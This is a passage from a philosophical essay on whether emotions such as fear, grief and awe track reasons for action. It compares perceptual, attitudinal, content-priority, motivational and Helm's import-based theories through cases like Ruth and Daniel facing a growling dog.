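They argue that if the evaluation were part of an emotion's content, Julianne and John would be reacting to different things. This is not decisive, because a perceptual theorist can say that Julianne and John perceive different values in one dog, just as one person might notice its colour and another its size. The questions we ask about emotions support their theory better. People adopt attitudes for reasons, so it makes sense to ask Julianne why she is afraid.

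According to Deonna and Teroni, fear is an attitude that consists in a felt readiness of the whole body. When you fear a dog, you feel your body preparing to limit what the dog might do to you, perhaps by running or by attacking first. In anger you feel it preparing to retaliate, and in sadness you feel it held back from dealing with something. In their example, a driver who sees a truck bearing down on him feels his whole body geared towards the truck. Afterwards, at the roadside, he notices his pounding heart and tight stomach one by one. So they can agree with James that fear consists of bodily feeling and still say that the driver was afraid of the truck.

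Deonna and Teroni's proposal works well for threats such as dogs and trucks, and they extend it to someone whose doctoral thesis has vanished from her computer. She has nothing to run from, but she feels much the same threat in her body. Jonathan Mitchell, in *The Bodily-Attitudinal Theory of Emotion*, objects that some emotions seem to involve no bodily feeling. Deonna and Teroni allow that regret and pride may be hard cases, and say that someone could keep their general theory and treat these as attitudes felt in some way other than through the body.

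It is also doubtful that readiness of this kind is enough for fear. A fencer feels her whole body ready to stop her opponent's blade, but she may be enjoying herself rather than feeling afraid. Defenders of this view could say that the full pattern of bodily feeling is different in fear, but they would then have to describe the difference without mentioning danger.

Mitchell suggests that felt readiness to act may be part of how the object appears. The bear would then look like something to get away from, and the emotion's content would again include the value. Deonna and Teroni quote a passage from the psychologist Nico Frijda that seems to fit this suggestion better than their own view. Frijda says that readiness to act turns a neutral world into one with "places of danger and openings towards safety", which describes the hiker's surroundings rather than her body.

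### Taking a position on a danger

Müller agrees that emotions are attitudes people have for reasons, but he thinks this also implies that if the hiker is afraid because the bear is dangerous, she must already have registered the danger. In his 2019 book, *The World-Directedness of Emotional Feeling*, he calls the feeling a *position-taking*, a response to value that depends closely on what the person cares about. On this view, fear would be something like a felt stand against the bear.

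Müller gives his main argument in a later paper, *In Defense of the Content-Priority View of Emotion* (2021), where he distinguishes two senses of "response". In one sense, skin responds to sunlight by burning, whether or not anyone has noticed the sun. In the other, Maria moves her queen in response to Peter's moving his pawn, which she can do only if she has noticed his move. He thinks that emotions are responses in the second sense.

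1. If the hiker is afraid of the bear, the bear's presence is a reason for which she is afraid.
2. A consideration can be a reason for which someone feels something only if she takes it to count in favour of that feeling.
3. The bear's presence counts in favour of fear only because the bear is dangerous.
4. People must be aware of a consideration before they can respond to it.
5. So the hiker was aware of the bear as dangerous before she was afraid.

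The first step has some support, since it would be odd to say that Sam is glad he won the race but has no idea that he won. An obvious objection to the third step is that Mary, asked why she is afraid of a dog, may mention its sharp teeth and aggression but not danger. Müller replies that the same teeth might please someone who keeps the dog to guard her house. The teeth count in favour of fear only as part of what makes the dog dangerous, so Mary must see them that way.

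He also compares emotions with actions such as thanking and criticising. You cannot thank someone unless you take him to have done some good, so "I thanked him because he helped me" is a nearly empty explanation. "I'm afraid of it because it's dangerous" is nearly empty in the same way. Indignation and harsh criticism are also alike, since both are negative responses to a wrong. It is hard to see how indignation could be a kind of disapproval if the indignant person had not registered anything to disapprove of.

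The argument is strong for adults who could explain themselves, but less convincing for a toddler or a dog that is afraid of thunder. The second step resembles Jones's requirement that a reason-responder understand her reasons as reasons, which Jones thought animals do not meet. Müller can reply that the thunder only has to strike the dog as threatening. But then the dog is aware of a threat without taking it to favour anything, so the second step no longer holds for every emotion.

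The fourth step also mixes the idea that responding to something requires a distinct awareness of it with the idea that this awareness must come earlier. The first is right, but the second is less clear, because a dancer can respond to music as she hears it. This matters little to Müller, who mainly needs the awareness and the response to be distinct, but it affects what we should expect to find when we look for the earlier state.

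### What the earlier awareness could be

Mitchell (2019), in *Pre-emotional value awareness and the content-priority view*, argues that any state that makes people aware of a value before they have the emotion would usually have to be conscious. Defenders of the content-priority view say that Sally's fear of a dog makes sense to her because the dog already seemed fearsome. An unconscious process in her brain could cause her fear, but it couldn't make the fear intelligible to her. Defenders therefore cannot simply appeal to the fast, automatic appraisals that many psychologists think trigger emotions.

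A judgement would be conscious, but Mitchell thinks emotions don't always require one. Infants can be afraid, though they probably can't judge that something is fearsome. He also imagines a woman who has spent her life in a small grey room and then stands at the edge of the Grand Canyon. She is overcome with awe, but she had no concept of the awesome, so she couldn't have first judged the view to be awesome. And when a rat darts out in front of someone walking by a canal, she shudders in disgust too quickly to have judged anything.

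Perception looks more promising, because what people care about shapes what they see. A pilot coming in to land looks at the runway with safety in mind and is calm, but sees nothing that would make fear appropriate. Mitchell then imagines a car swerving towards you as you cross a road. Fear is appropriate here, but you would struggle to find a calm perception of the danger that came before it.

The remaining candidate is a special, non-emotional feeling of value. The philosopher Kevin Mulligan suggests that a joke can strike us as funny without amusing us. Mitchell thinks this is just mild amusement without laughter. He adds that if you told a friend the *Mona Lisa* had struck you as beautiful but not moved you, your friend would think you were not making sense.

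That seems wrong. A visitor with a headache can see that a painting is beautiful but feel little, and a depressed mother can see that her daughter's success is wonderful but be unable to enjoy it. Mitchell could reply that these people are only judging, perhaps with concepts they acquired through past emotions. Even so, the cases show that people can at least sometimes recognise a value without having the matching emotion at the time.

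Grief supports the opposite view, that emotions perceive value. Furtak (2022), commenting on Müller's book, argues that someone can know a fact without feeling aware of what it means, and that only an emotional reaction such as grief registers a loss. This seems true of a widow who arranges a funeral efficiently and breaks down a month later over a second coffee cup. But Müller could say that the widow knew all along that she had suffered a loss and was slow to respond to it. Neither description seems obviously better.

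Müller answers the point about speed by saying that people often react too fast to notice what they are reacting to. You might back away from someone who stands too close when he talks, and only later work out why, by imagining him at various distances. If you do the same with the swerving car, you may realise that you were frightened because it was going too fast for you to be sure of avoiding it. He admits that people can mislead themselves when they do this, but thinks the risk is lower when the answer has to resonate with the remembered emotion.

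This method can show which features of the car your fear depended on, but not that you were aware of them as a danger beforehand, because responses in the sunburn sense also depend on particular features. When you imagine the car coming closer and something "clicks", that click is presumably a twinge of fear. So the method doesn't separate the fear from the awareness that was supposed to precede it.

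Müller also answers that he does not need to say exactly what the earlier state is. Philosophers of language credit speakers with an implicit grasp of rules they cannot state, because this makes sense of how speakers use words. We may likewise have to credit frightened people with an awareness of danger. But if this awareness is like a speaker's grasp of rules, it may not be conscious in the way Mitchell requires. Mitchell and Müller are partly arguing about different things, since Mitchell asks what makes fear intelligible to the person who has it, while Müller asks what we must suppose about someone before we can coherently describe her as afraid of a bear.

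### Whether the reasons run out

Deonna and Teroni had already raised a different objection to prior awareness of value. If the hiker justifies her fear by saying that the bear is dangerous, we can ask why she thinks so. If her earlier awareness was a judgement, it needs reasons of its own, and she cannot cite her fear without arguing in a circle. If it was an intuition, she can end the questioning too easily. A man who can say only that he intuited that a remark was offensive, when everyone else finds it innocent, has not justified his anger.

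Their alternative is that the reasons are ultimately ordinary facts. Given where you are standing, a dog's big teeth and erratic behaviour may be all there is to its being dangerous. On their account, your fear is justified if you base it on your awareness of features that in fact amount to a danger in your situation, even if you haven't first recognised them as a danger. This also explains why the guard dog's owner can be pleased by its teeth, since in her situation they amount to something else.

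A critic may say that you could be aware of the animal's teeth and behaviour without seeing that they make it dangerous. Deonna and Teroni reply that you may have learned to recognise animals that are likely to attack, and that this ability requires no judgement about value. That seems right, but this ability is close to what Müller was asking for. The disagreement may be over whether using it already counts as being aware of a danger.

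If every awareness of value were itself a response to value, each response would need another awareness before it, and the regress would be infinite. Müller avoids this by treating the awareness that precedes an emotion as something like seeing, which people do not do for reasons. But this means he accepts a perception of value before the emotion, while he denies that the emotion itself is such a perception. Someone who doubts that fear reliably detects danger can raise the same doubt about whatever comes before fear.

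### One feeling that does both

Mitchell thinks we don't have to choose between saying that an emotion perceives a value and saying that it responds to one. Suppose you hear Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and are overcome with joy. You heard the music before you felt the joy, so your joy can be a response to the music. But the music may seem joyous to you only once you feel the joy. So a single feeling could respond to an object and also present its value to you for the first time.

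Mitchell has since developed this into a full theory in *Emotion as feeling towards value* (2021), which argues that emotional experiences are a distinct kind of state that we should not model on perceptions, judgements or bodily feelings. They include felt attitudes that represent the values of their objects. So he agrees with Deonna and Teroni that emotions are attitudes, but he holds that value is part of their content and that the attitudes are not bodily. His earlier article, *The Attitudinal Opacity of Emotional Experience* (2020), supports this by observing that people who attend to an emotion mainly find themselves feeling positively or negatively about something, while bare bodily sensations are much less prominent.

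*Who Needs Values When We Have Valuing* (de Sousa, 2022) reports an argument from Müller's book that seems to rule out such a theory. The argument is that perceptual views are incoherent because they require an emotion to apprehend its formal object and respond to it at the same time. You can't find out about a danger by responding to it if you have to know about it before you can respond.

This does not refute Mitchell, because he says that people respond to one thing and become aware of another. The hiker responds to the bear, including its size and claws, and her fear presents it as dangerous. But then danger is not strictly her reason for being afraid, so Mitchell has to find another meaning for "I'm afraid because it's dangerous". He suggests that fear makes sense to the person feeling it simply because it is directed at a danger. That may be enough for most purposes, though it makes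 the sentence less like "I thanked him because he helped me" than it sounds.

The examples on each side suggest that emotions may not all work the same way. If a ranger warns the hiker that a dangerous bear is ahead and she becomes afraid, her fear responds to a danger she already knew about. But the woman at the Grand Canyon seems to discover through her awe that anything could be so magnificent. Philosophers on both sides want one account of emotion, but none of the arguments shows that a single account fits every emotion.

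### How far emotions resemble actions

If emotions are not much like perceptions, they may be more like actions. Naar (2023), in *Emotions and the Action Analogy*, takes this comparison further than most. We can ask for a person's reasons for both emotions and actions, and both can conflict with the person's judgement without contradicting it. Each type of emotion also has what he calls *action counterparts*, which are actions that the same value makes appropriate. Danger makes fear appropriate, but also running or staying still. An emotion can be appropriate when a counterpart action is not, since a mildly offensive remark may deserve anger but not retaliation.

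On this view, danger counts in favour of fear much as it counts in favour of running. Perception has nothing like this, because the redness of a tomato doesn't count in favour of seeing it as red.

Naar does not conclude that emotions are actions. Nobody becomes angry with a friend by choosing to. You can stop brushing your teeth just by deciding to, but you usually calm down indirectly, by breathing slowly or thinking about something else.

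People have reasons for their emotions but do not choose them, and this is a problem for philosophers of action. Many of them, including Anscombe and Donald Davidson, accept that anyone who does something for a reason does it intentionally. *Why are Actions but not Emotions Done Intentionally* presents emotions as counterexamples. A person trembling with fear or exploding with anger is in a sense doing something, and doing it for a reason, but not intentionally. A defender of the principle could say that only the fear has a reason and that the trembling is one of its effects. But people would still fear things for reasons without intending to, so having a reason cannot be what makes an action intentional.

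Naar suggests that an emotion is a command that a person gives herself. The hiker's fear would be a command to run or hide, which would explain why fear tends to make people do these things. Giving a command is usually an action, but he thinks something can be a command without being an action. He compares an emotion to a tattoo someone got to protest racism, which keeps communicating the protest even when nobody is doing anything. Unlike pain, which may also be a kind of command, an emotion comes from the person herself because she forms it for reasons.

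He offers this only as a sketch. It suits emotions such as fear and anger better than ones such as awe and grief, because it is hard to say what awe and grief command.

### What kind of reasons emotions have

Silva argued against Jones that there can be a reason for an emotion whether or not the person can reflect on it. Silva also proposes that facts relate to emotions differently from how they relate to beliefs and to actions.

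Reasons for belief all bear on whether the belief is true. Reasons for action can come from many values at once. You might go to the opera for the music, for the company and because you want certain people to see you there. Reasons for fear are narrower, because only danger counts, not how useful the fear would be. If looking angry would get you your way, you have a reason to look angry, but that doesn't show that your anger would be justified. Emotions resemble beliefs in this respect, since the comfort of believing that your cat is alive is no evidence that it is.

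Silva adds that people can suspend judgement about whether something is true, but can only act or not act, and feel or not feel. This is the weakest of the contrasts, because someone still deciding whether to go to the beach seems to be in much the same position as someone suspending judgement.

Because reasons for emotion are narrow, an emotion can track them without tracking reasons for action. Suppose the hiker knows that bears chase people who run. The bear's dangerousness gives her a reason to be afraid, and fear makes her want to run, but she has good reason to back away slowly. A fear that reliably detects danger therefore reliably detects a reason for *fear*, but whether it also points to the right action depends on facts about bears that her fear doesn't supply.

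Barry Maguire rejects the assumption that there are reasons for emotions, and Naar cites him as the main dissenter from the idea that values are such reasons. Maguire argued in 2018, roughly, that reasons have weights and combine to settle what someone should do, while the facts that make an emotion fitting do not. Silva's example of a person who wins an award and then finds that someone has vandalised her car helps to illustrate this. Her joy and her anger are both fitting, and she doesn't have to give up either. But if she had to choose between staying at the party and going to the police, her reasons would compete.

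David Faraci replied in 2020 that Maguire had not given grounds to deny that there are reasons for emotions. Considerations can compete over a single emotion. If a colleague breaks a promise, the inconvenience he caused counts in favour of being angry with him, and his having slept badly counts against it. Maguire could say that these facts only help determine how badly the colleague behaved, and that his behaviour then makes a certain degree of anger fitting. That description is possible, but the facts still seem to add up the way reasons do.

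The dispute matters more to the action analogy than to the tracking view. Even if Maguire is right that the bear's danger only makes fear fitting, the danger is still a reason to leave. We can also accept Maguire's argument and still ask what the hiker is afraid of and why, since these questions are about her motivating reasons.

### Where a reason for action could enter

These views disagree about whether the hiker needs her fear in order to become aware of her reason to leave.

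| View | How she becomes aware of the danger | What her fear is | Where her reason to leave could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual theory | By being afraid | A perception of the danger | With the fear |
| Mitchell | By being afraid of a bear she has already seen | A felt attitude that presents the danger | With the fear |
| Deonna and Teroni | By fearing a bear whose threatening features she has already noticed | A felt bodily readiness | With the features she noticed, or in a judgement she makes because she is afraid |
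| Müller | Before she is afraid | A stand against the danger | Before the fear |
| Naar | In any way that lets her respond to it | A command to herself | With whatever makes the command appropriate |

Someone who holds either of the first two views can say that fear gives the hiker her reason, in the sense of making her aware of it. Her calm companion, who sees the same bear, may need someone to tell him to leave.

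On Müller's view, the companion may have noticed the danger too. If so, he has the same reason as the hiker and is aware of it in the same way, but only she has taken a stand on it. Her fear could still track her reason to leave, in the weak sense that she is usually afraid when she has such a reason. But that would be because her earlier awareness was accurate, much as a person's shouts of "Fire!" track fires if she has good eyesight. Her fear might also help her realise later what she had noticed, if she asks herself why she is afraid.

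Deonna and Teroni take a position between these two views. The hiker has already seen the claws and the cubs, which make up the danger and so give her a reason to leave. But she may not have connected them until she felt her body preparing to get away. They think people learn what "dangerous" means largely from situations in which they were afraid. They also think a frightened person typically forms particular desires in light of her fear, such as the desire to climb the nearest tree.

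It is hard to see how commanding oneself could add a reason to act in the way that an officer's order can give a soldier a new reason. The hiker already has a reason to run if the brown shape is a bear, and telling herself to run does not give her one if it is a boulder.

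## The argument that tracking accounts leave out the feeling

Morag doubts that emotions track reasons because they misfire so often. Mary Carman's objection in *Intentional Feelings, Practical Agency, and Normative Commitments* would apply even to someone whose emotions never misfired. She questions the view that emotions help people act by tracking reason-giving considerations through their intentional content, which is what the emotions represent. She argues that if we attend to what emotions feel like, and accept that these feelings are themselves directed at things, this view is incomplete at best and may be "fundamentally misguided". She still thinks emotion has a role in practical agency, and suggests commitments may explain that role better.

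These two conclusions need different support. To conclude that tracking is only part of how emotions guide action, Carman must show that the feeling helps in some way that tracking doesn't cover, even if emotions also track reasons. To conclude that the approach is fundamentally misguided, she needs a reason to think that emotions don't contribute to action by tracking reasons, or at least don't do so through their content. She would then have to explain away cases such as the deferential wife, whose anger seems to reveal a wrong that she doesn't recognize because of her beliefs.

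There are at least three ways to argue from directed feelings to one of these conclusions. They are reconstructions, and Carman may not endorse any of them. We can test them on a simple case. Ruth and Daniel are walking down a lane when a loose dog growls at them. Both think it is dangerous, and if asked why, both would mention that its teeth are bared and no owner is around. Ruth is afraid, but Daniel, who used to work in a kennel, is calm. They both back away.

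### The same danger with and without fear

According to the tracking view, Ruth's fear helps her because it represents the dog as dangerous, and the danger is a reason to back away. But Daniel's calm belief also represents the dog as dangerous, so he is aware of the same reason and acts on it. If Ruth's fear contributes only a representation of the danger, the feeling itself does not help her to act. So if the feeling does help, the tracking view is incomplete.

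Much depends on whether the feeling helps guide what Ruth does. If it only makes her voice shake, a tracking theorist can ignore it, because a shaking voice doesn't guide action. The feeling might have helped her notice the danger, whereas Daniel relied on what he learned at the kennel. But tracking theorists already say that emotions do this, and Ruth no longer needs help noticing the danger once she and Daniel agree that the dog is dangerous, though her fear continues until she is well up the lane.

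The philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who has defended an evaluative account of emotion since the 1980s, thinks a continuing feeling can hold an evaluation in mind without explicit reflection. A driver doesn't deliberate about the consequences of swerving, but if she drifts out of her lane, an anxious awareness that she could crash brings her back. Ruth's fear may likewise keep the dog in her thoughts during a phone call that would distract Daniel.

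Greenspan also argues that the discomfort of an emotion is itself a reason to act. Because fear is unpleasant, Ruth has a pro tanto reason to change the situation that frightens her, in addition to the reason the danger gives her. She therefore has two reasons to back away, while Daniel has only one. Pleasant emotions such as joy and pride give people a reason to keep up whatever makes those emotions appropriate.

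This may seem to treat fear like a headache, which is a reason to skip a disco but offers little guidance about how to live. Greenspan answers with the example of someone who hates discos. She expects an evening at one to be so awful that she couldn't stand it, and that makes the prospect even worse. Her evaluation and her discomfort reinforce each other, and are harder to argue away together than either would be alone.

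That describes dread well, but the emotion doesn't track the extra reason. Suppose the dog is an old labrador with a cough. Ruth's fear then has no danger to detect, but it still makes her uncomfortable, and so creates some reason for her to move away. Greenspan's view therefore supports Carman's weaker conclusion, that tracking accounts are incomplete, but it implies that what they leave out is a further reason.

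Discomfort also gives people reasons to do things that danger gives them no reason to do. If Ruth had a fast-acting sedative in her pocket, she could end her discomfort and stay next to the dog. Andrea Scarantino, in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, makes a similar objection to the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who thinks that fear includes a signal meaning "less of this", where "this" is the fear itself. Scarantino points out that taking a pill or running towards a tiger to die sooner would satisfy the signal, but fear doesn't motivate people to do either. Greenspan has a better answer than Prinz because she thinks the discomfort is itself about something. Ruth is uncomfortable about the dog, and a sedative would do nothing about the dog. But then the danger is what makes backing away better than taking the sedative, and Daniel knows about the danger too.

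Greenspan also does not think that Daniel lacks something he ought to have. In her view, evidence can make an emotion appropriate without rationally requiring it. Someone waiting for a medical test result may reasonably feel worried, feel hopeful or put the matter out of her mind. If Greenspan is right, people can often do without whatever fear contributes to practical agency.

Döring thinks that an emotion can both motivate and justify an action, and she gives the feeling a different role. According to Scarantino, she explained the motivation in 2003 by the emotion's "feeling-dimension". So Ruth's feeling would move her, and what her fear represents would justify her moving. The feeling then has a role, but Daniel moved too, so people evidently have other sources of motivation. A feeling that only supplied motivation would also be much like the undirected sensation in the add-on view.

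Döring would reject this way of dividing the emotion, because she thinks Ruth perceives the danger *by* feeling something about the dog. If Döring is right, Ruth's fear and Daniel's belief may represent the dog differently, but the argument that Ruth's feeling is idle relies on the premise that they represent it in the same way.

### When the content and the feeling are inseparable

If Goldie is right that what a fear is about cannot be separated from how it feels, Ruth's fear represents something that Daniel's belief does not, even though they would both say "that dog is dangerous". It is less clear that what her feeling adds involves reasons.

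Ruth can weigh the danger against the fact that her bus leaves from the other end of the lane in five minutes. She can also mention the danger to Daniel and remember it next week when she chooses a route. People ordinarily do these things with reasons, but Ruth can't do any of them with the content of her fear if that content exists only in the feeling. A critic might draw Carman's stronger conclusion, that the content is not a consideration at all and that it was a mistake to look for the role of emotion among reasons.

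This argument confuses a consideration with someone's way of being aware of it. A cook who sees that a tomato is red can't share her visual experience with a friend, but she can tell him that the tomato is red and take its colour into account when she makes lunch. Similarly, the way the danger appears to Ruth is hers alone, but her reason to back away is the danger itself, which Daniel is also aware of.

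We still need to know what this special way of being aware contributes. In *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, Marilie Coetsee argues that feeling can be part of what it takes to appreciate a consideration *as* a reason. She starts with Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim although he believes that helping is wrong. Huck seems to deserve credit only if he somehow appreciates the moral reasons for helping. Coetsee proposes that he feels those considerations as a force directing him towards helping.

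Coetsee defends the proposal with characters adapted from *Romeo and Juliet*. Juliet sees her cousin Tybalt punch Benvolio. Benvolio's pain disturbs her and she tries to make Tybalt stop, but she can explain this only by saying that she is a softie. Another cousin, Silas, is a psychopath who happens to do what Juliet does. Coetsee describes several versions of him, including these.

- **Lucky tracking:** Evolution has given Silas a mental representation that occurs when he sees assaults, thefts and murders. It gives him a sense of weirdness, so he tries to stop whatever is happening.
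- **Itching:** Other people's pain makes Silas feel itchy, and he stops the pain to relieve the itch. His reactions otherwise match Juliet's.
- **Belief:** Silas accepts the correct moral theory from an expert and correctly infers that helping Benvolio is the moral thing to do. But he doesn't feel that the pain has any bearing on what to do.

Coetsee concludes that someone can track moral reasons, react to them as a good person would, or hold true beliefs about them without appreciating them. Juliet experiences the pain as calling on her to step in, but Silas does not.

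Coetsee distinguishes feeling directed towards an action from feeling pushed into it. A claustrophobic person may feel pushed, by a compulsion to open a door. Jasmine, a young jazz pianist who knows no theory, instead hears a G-seventh chord as directing her to a C-major-seventh. Similarly, a shopper who loves steak and has no appetite for tofu may feel that the cruelty of the meat industry points her to the tofu. Coetsee also argues that such feelings represent something. If a man persuades himself that he need not give food to a beggar but still feels that he must, his feeling clashes with his judgement, much as an optical illusion does. There is no such clash when he has an itch that he judges it would be better not to have.

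If Coetsee is right, Ruth can weigh what she feels. In Coetsee's example, you may feel that your elderly neighbour's loneliness and love of baseball favour taking her to a game, without feeling that they override your reasons to finish your errands. Ruth could likewise feel that the danger favours going back up the lane and that the bus favours going past the dog. Feeling would then be essential to how she grasps her reasons, and Carman's objection would become a suggestion for improving the tracking view.

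But Coetsee deliberately avoids basing her account on emotion. She thinks that a God without emotions, or a stoic Kantian like Mr Spock, might still appreciate moral reasons, so long as they were conscious. Likewise, Daniel may feel the danger pointing him away from the dog without being afraid. He need not be like the version of Silas who has only the expert's theory, so we still don't know what Ruth's fear adds. Her fear may even be more like the claustrophobic's compulsion than the pianist's sense of direction. Frightened people often say that they *had* to get out, but rarely that something called on them to leave.

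Some versions of Silas are also less convincing than others. If ointment would satisfy the itching Silas as well as Benvolio's recovery would, then he doesn't react as Juliet does. If it wouldn't, and he would go on worrying about Benvolio after the itch had gone, it is hard to believe that an itch is all he feels. The case of lucky tracking is more persuasive, because there reliably detecting a reason is clearly not the same as appreciating it. Jones distinguished reason-trackers from reason-responders on the same grounds.

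### If the evaluation lies in the attitude

Attitudinal theorists deny that Ruth's fear represents the dog as dangerous, because they place the evaluation in her attitude towards it. A critic could use this to argue that the tracking view is fundamentally misguided. The reason to back away is that the dog is dangerous. If Ruth's fear doesn't represent this, it doesn't present her with a reason.

Müller's view leads to a similar result, because it implies that Ruth was aware of the danger before she felt anything. Pál-Wallin goes further and argues that emotions are not representations at all, so accurate representation cannot be what makes an emotion fitting. He thinks people express what they care about through their emotions. Ruth's fear would then express her concern for her safety but would not represent the danger, just as a cheer does not represent a goal.

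The argument needs attitudinal theory as an extra premise. The claim that emotional feelings are directed at the world is not enough, since Mitchell accepts it and still holds that the feelings represent value. Attitudinal theory is at least as controversial as the tracking view.

An attitudinal theorist can still say that ordinary facts are reasons. The fact that the dog is loose, growling and a few feet away counts in favour of backing off, and Ruth's fear can be about all of this without representing it as dangerous. In the earlier *Emotionally guiding our actions*, Carman assumed that emotions have evaluative content, but she remarked in a note that her account would need little change if their content were not evaluative. This makes sense because she relied on people's cares to explain how they treat what an emotion picks out as a reason. Ruth cares about not getting bitten, so the bared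 teeth can strike her as a reason to leave whichever theory of content is correct. Unless Carman has changed her mind, attitudinal theory doesn't seem a promising basis for her later conclusion.

A defender could also give up the idea that emotions track reasons through their content. A smoke alarm tracks fires, although its ringing doesn't describe them. If Ruth is afraid only of dangerous dogs, her fear tracks danger whether or not it represents danger. But this would lose much of what made the perceptual theory attractive, because Ruth would no longer be aware of the danger simply in being afraid. If she had no other evidence, she might have to infer the danger from her fear, like Goldie's sleeper who wakes with the hairs on his neck standing up.

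### What a loss gives a mourner reason to do

Fear suits the tracking view well because there is an obvious thing to do about a danger, but grief is harder for the view to explain. Suppose Helen's husband has died, and the loss is as great as it seems to her. Her grief fits its object, but no action relates to her loss as backing away relates to the dog. Scarantino observes that emotions such as grief and sadness seem by their nature to make people refrain from acting. Helen turns down invitations and leaves her post unopened, but it would be odd to say that her husband's death counts in favour of leaving the post unopened.

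A tracking theorist could say that Helen's grief registers the loss of reasons she used to have. While her husband was alive, she had reason to book two seats at the theatre and to buy the marmalade only he liked. Now she doesn't, and her inactivity partly reflects this. But the solicitor who winds up the estate can work out the same changes, and cancel the second seat, without grieving. Grief may make these changes vivid to Helen, but she doesn't need to grieve to know about them.

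If Helen reorganised her life as efficiently as the solicitor would but never felt anything, many people would think that something was missing, even though she had overlooked no reason for action. She might have failed to respond to a reason to *grieve*. But as Silva argued, reasons for emotions are different from reasons for actions, and a theory about how emotions guide action can't simply count one as the other. Grief therefore supports Carman's claim that the tracking account is incomplete better than fear does. It doesn't show that the account is wrong about fear, and a defender can accept that it covers only some emotions.

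Greenspan suggests that there is always some reason to express an emotion, just as thinking that something is true gives a person some reason to say it. When someone acts out of an emotion, what she does outwardly fits what she feels, and she may value that fit for its own sake. This helps with grief. Helen's grief may give her a reason to visit the grave or wear her husband's old coat that the solicitor lacks. Once again the emotion supplies the reason instead of detecting it, though Greenspan accepts that other considerations can easily outweigh that reason.

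Her idea about discomfort works less well here. If the pain of grief gives Helen a reason to change her situation, the sensible thing might be to distract herself as quickly as possible. Some mourners want distraction, but others would regard it as a betrayal.

### Scarantino on emotion and motivation

Scarantino agrees that the leading theories leave something out, but he thinks it is motivation. Philosophers have mostly built their theories of emotion around appraisals or feelings, he says, and neither kind explains how people act when they are emotional. Emotional actions are typically impulsive. People want to act sooner rather than later, and they use only part of the available information. The actions are also flexible within limits. A frightened man may run, freeze, shut a door or make a phone call, but he won't take a nap. Involuntary bodily changes, such as trembling, typically accompany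 these actions.

Scarantino imagines two men at a circus from which a tiger has escaped. Regular Matt works in a bank, while Twin Matt is a marine whose training taught him not to be afraid. Both believe the tiger is dangerous, want to avoid danger and think they can escape by running. Twin Matt remembers where the exit is and picks up a small child on the way. When he finds the door locked, he stands still, because he once saw a documentary that recommended doing so. Regular Matt sweats and trembles, forgets where the exit is, mistakes a shadow for a second tiger and tramples the child. He remembers the documentary too, but he can't bring himself to stand still, and climbs a small tree within the tiger's reach.

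Because the two men have the same beliefs and desires, Scarantino concludes that beliefs and desires alone can't make an action emotional. This resembles the argument about Ruth and Daniel, but he doesn't think adding a feeling would solve the problem. Against Döring, he points out that some feelings, such as the feeling of a chair against your back, don't motivate anyone, so she needs to explain why emotional feelings do. He adds that some emotions may motivate people who don't feel them. He also thinks both Matts might have a felt representation of the tiger as dangerous, although only one of them acts emotionally.

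The claim that both Matts might feel the danger is questionable. If Twin Matt's feeling presented the tiger to him just as Regular Matt's does, it is hard to see why we should call him calm. Döring's friend at the zoo was calm until he saw the open cage, and on her account, the change was that he came to feel the danger. Unfelt emotions are a more serious problem for anyone who thinks feelings help to guide action. Goldie's driver swerved skilfully and noticed his fear only afterwards. If he felt nothing at the time, something else guided him. Goldie could reply that the driver had feelings about the oncoming car but was too busy to notice them.

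In Scarantino's theory, an emotion is a tendency to act, or to refrain from acting, that takes priority over other goals. Each type has the function of occurring in response to something particular, such as danger or offence. Fear has the abstract goal of safety, and the frightened person finds a way to reach it that suits the situation. Scarantino calls the perception of bodily changes a "side show" to the pursuit of this goal.

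Scarantino keeps a modest form of tracking, in which Ruth's fear has the function of responding to danger even if it sometimes misfires. This is close to what Morag calls the Normative version. But the danger alone doesn't explain how Ruth acts once she is afraid, since Daniel knows about it too. He thinks we also need to say that getting away from the dog has taken priority over catching the bus.

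Some emotional actions seem to have no reason behind them. Ruth might kick a fence post once she is safe, for example. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse called such actions "arational", meaning that people do them intentionally but not for a reason. *Voodoo Dolls and Angry Lions*, which Scarantino wrote with Nielsen, argues that Döring's account fails to explain them. Scarantino thinks they result from conflicting or thwarted motives, as when someone pierces a photograph of an enemy he can't reach. If such actions exist, we can't explain every emotional action by the reason the emotion tracked.

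A defender of the tracking view could accept most of this. The view concerns how emotions help people act well, and Regular Matt acts terribly. Twin Matt is the one who responds to his reasons, including his reason to pick up the child. Scarantino says that acting on partial information can be rational when there is no time to gather more, but his example shows how emotional motivation can lead someone away from what he has most reason to do.

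How this motivation works is still in dispute. In a 2026 reply to Moors in *Emotion Review*, Scarantino argues that emotions are not "goal-directed cycles". But even if he is right about how emotions motivate, giving an action priority is different from guiding what a person does. Suppose the bus is Ruth's last chance to see her dying father, and she decides to walk past the dog. Her fear still gives priority to getting away, so she has to act in spite of it. Carman needs the feeling to contribute to how Ruth herself guides her actions, and a strong urge to get away doesn't obviously do that.

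## Helm's view that to feel an emotion is to be committed to something's importance

Ruth and Daniel both back away from the growling dog, though only Ruth is afraid. The philosopher Bennett Helm thinks the difference is that, in being afraid, Ruth is committed to the importance of what the dog threatens, presumably her own safety, and therefore to feeling and doing other things later. He set out the theory in his book *Emotional Reason* (2001) and has developed it in many papers since.

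### Import and the focus of an emotion

Helm uses the word *import* for mattering to a person. In *Emotions and Motivation* (2009), he says that if something has import for you, it is at least worthy of your attention and action. By "worthy" he means that you generally have to be watchful and ready to act, not just that doing so would be a good idea. For example, it makes no sense to say that having a clean house matters to someone who hardly ever notices dirt. Someone who does care about it may still overlook a stain when he is busy with something more important.

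Philosophers usually distinguish an emotion's *target* from its *formal object*, and Helm also adds a third object, its *focus*. When his children tread mud into the house and he gets angry, the children are the target of his anger and offensiveness is its formal object. The focus is having a clean house, because this matters to him and explains why the mud offends him.

Suppose that Joan cares about her garden. She plants out her dahlias and runner beans, and that evening she hears that there will be a frost, which could kill them. She is afraid. The target of her fear is the frost, its formal object is danger, and its focus is the garden. Her lodger hears the same forecast and feels nothing. He knows as well as she does what frost can do to the plants, but he doesn't care about the garden.

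According to Helm, Joan's fear is warranted only if the garden really matters to her and the frost threatens it, or at least intelligibly seems to. Her fear would be unwarranted if she had lost all interest in the garden, or if she knew that everything she had planted was hardy.

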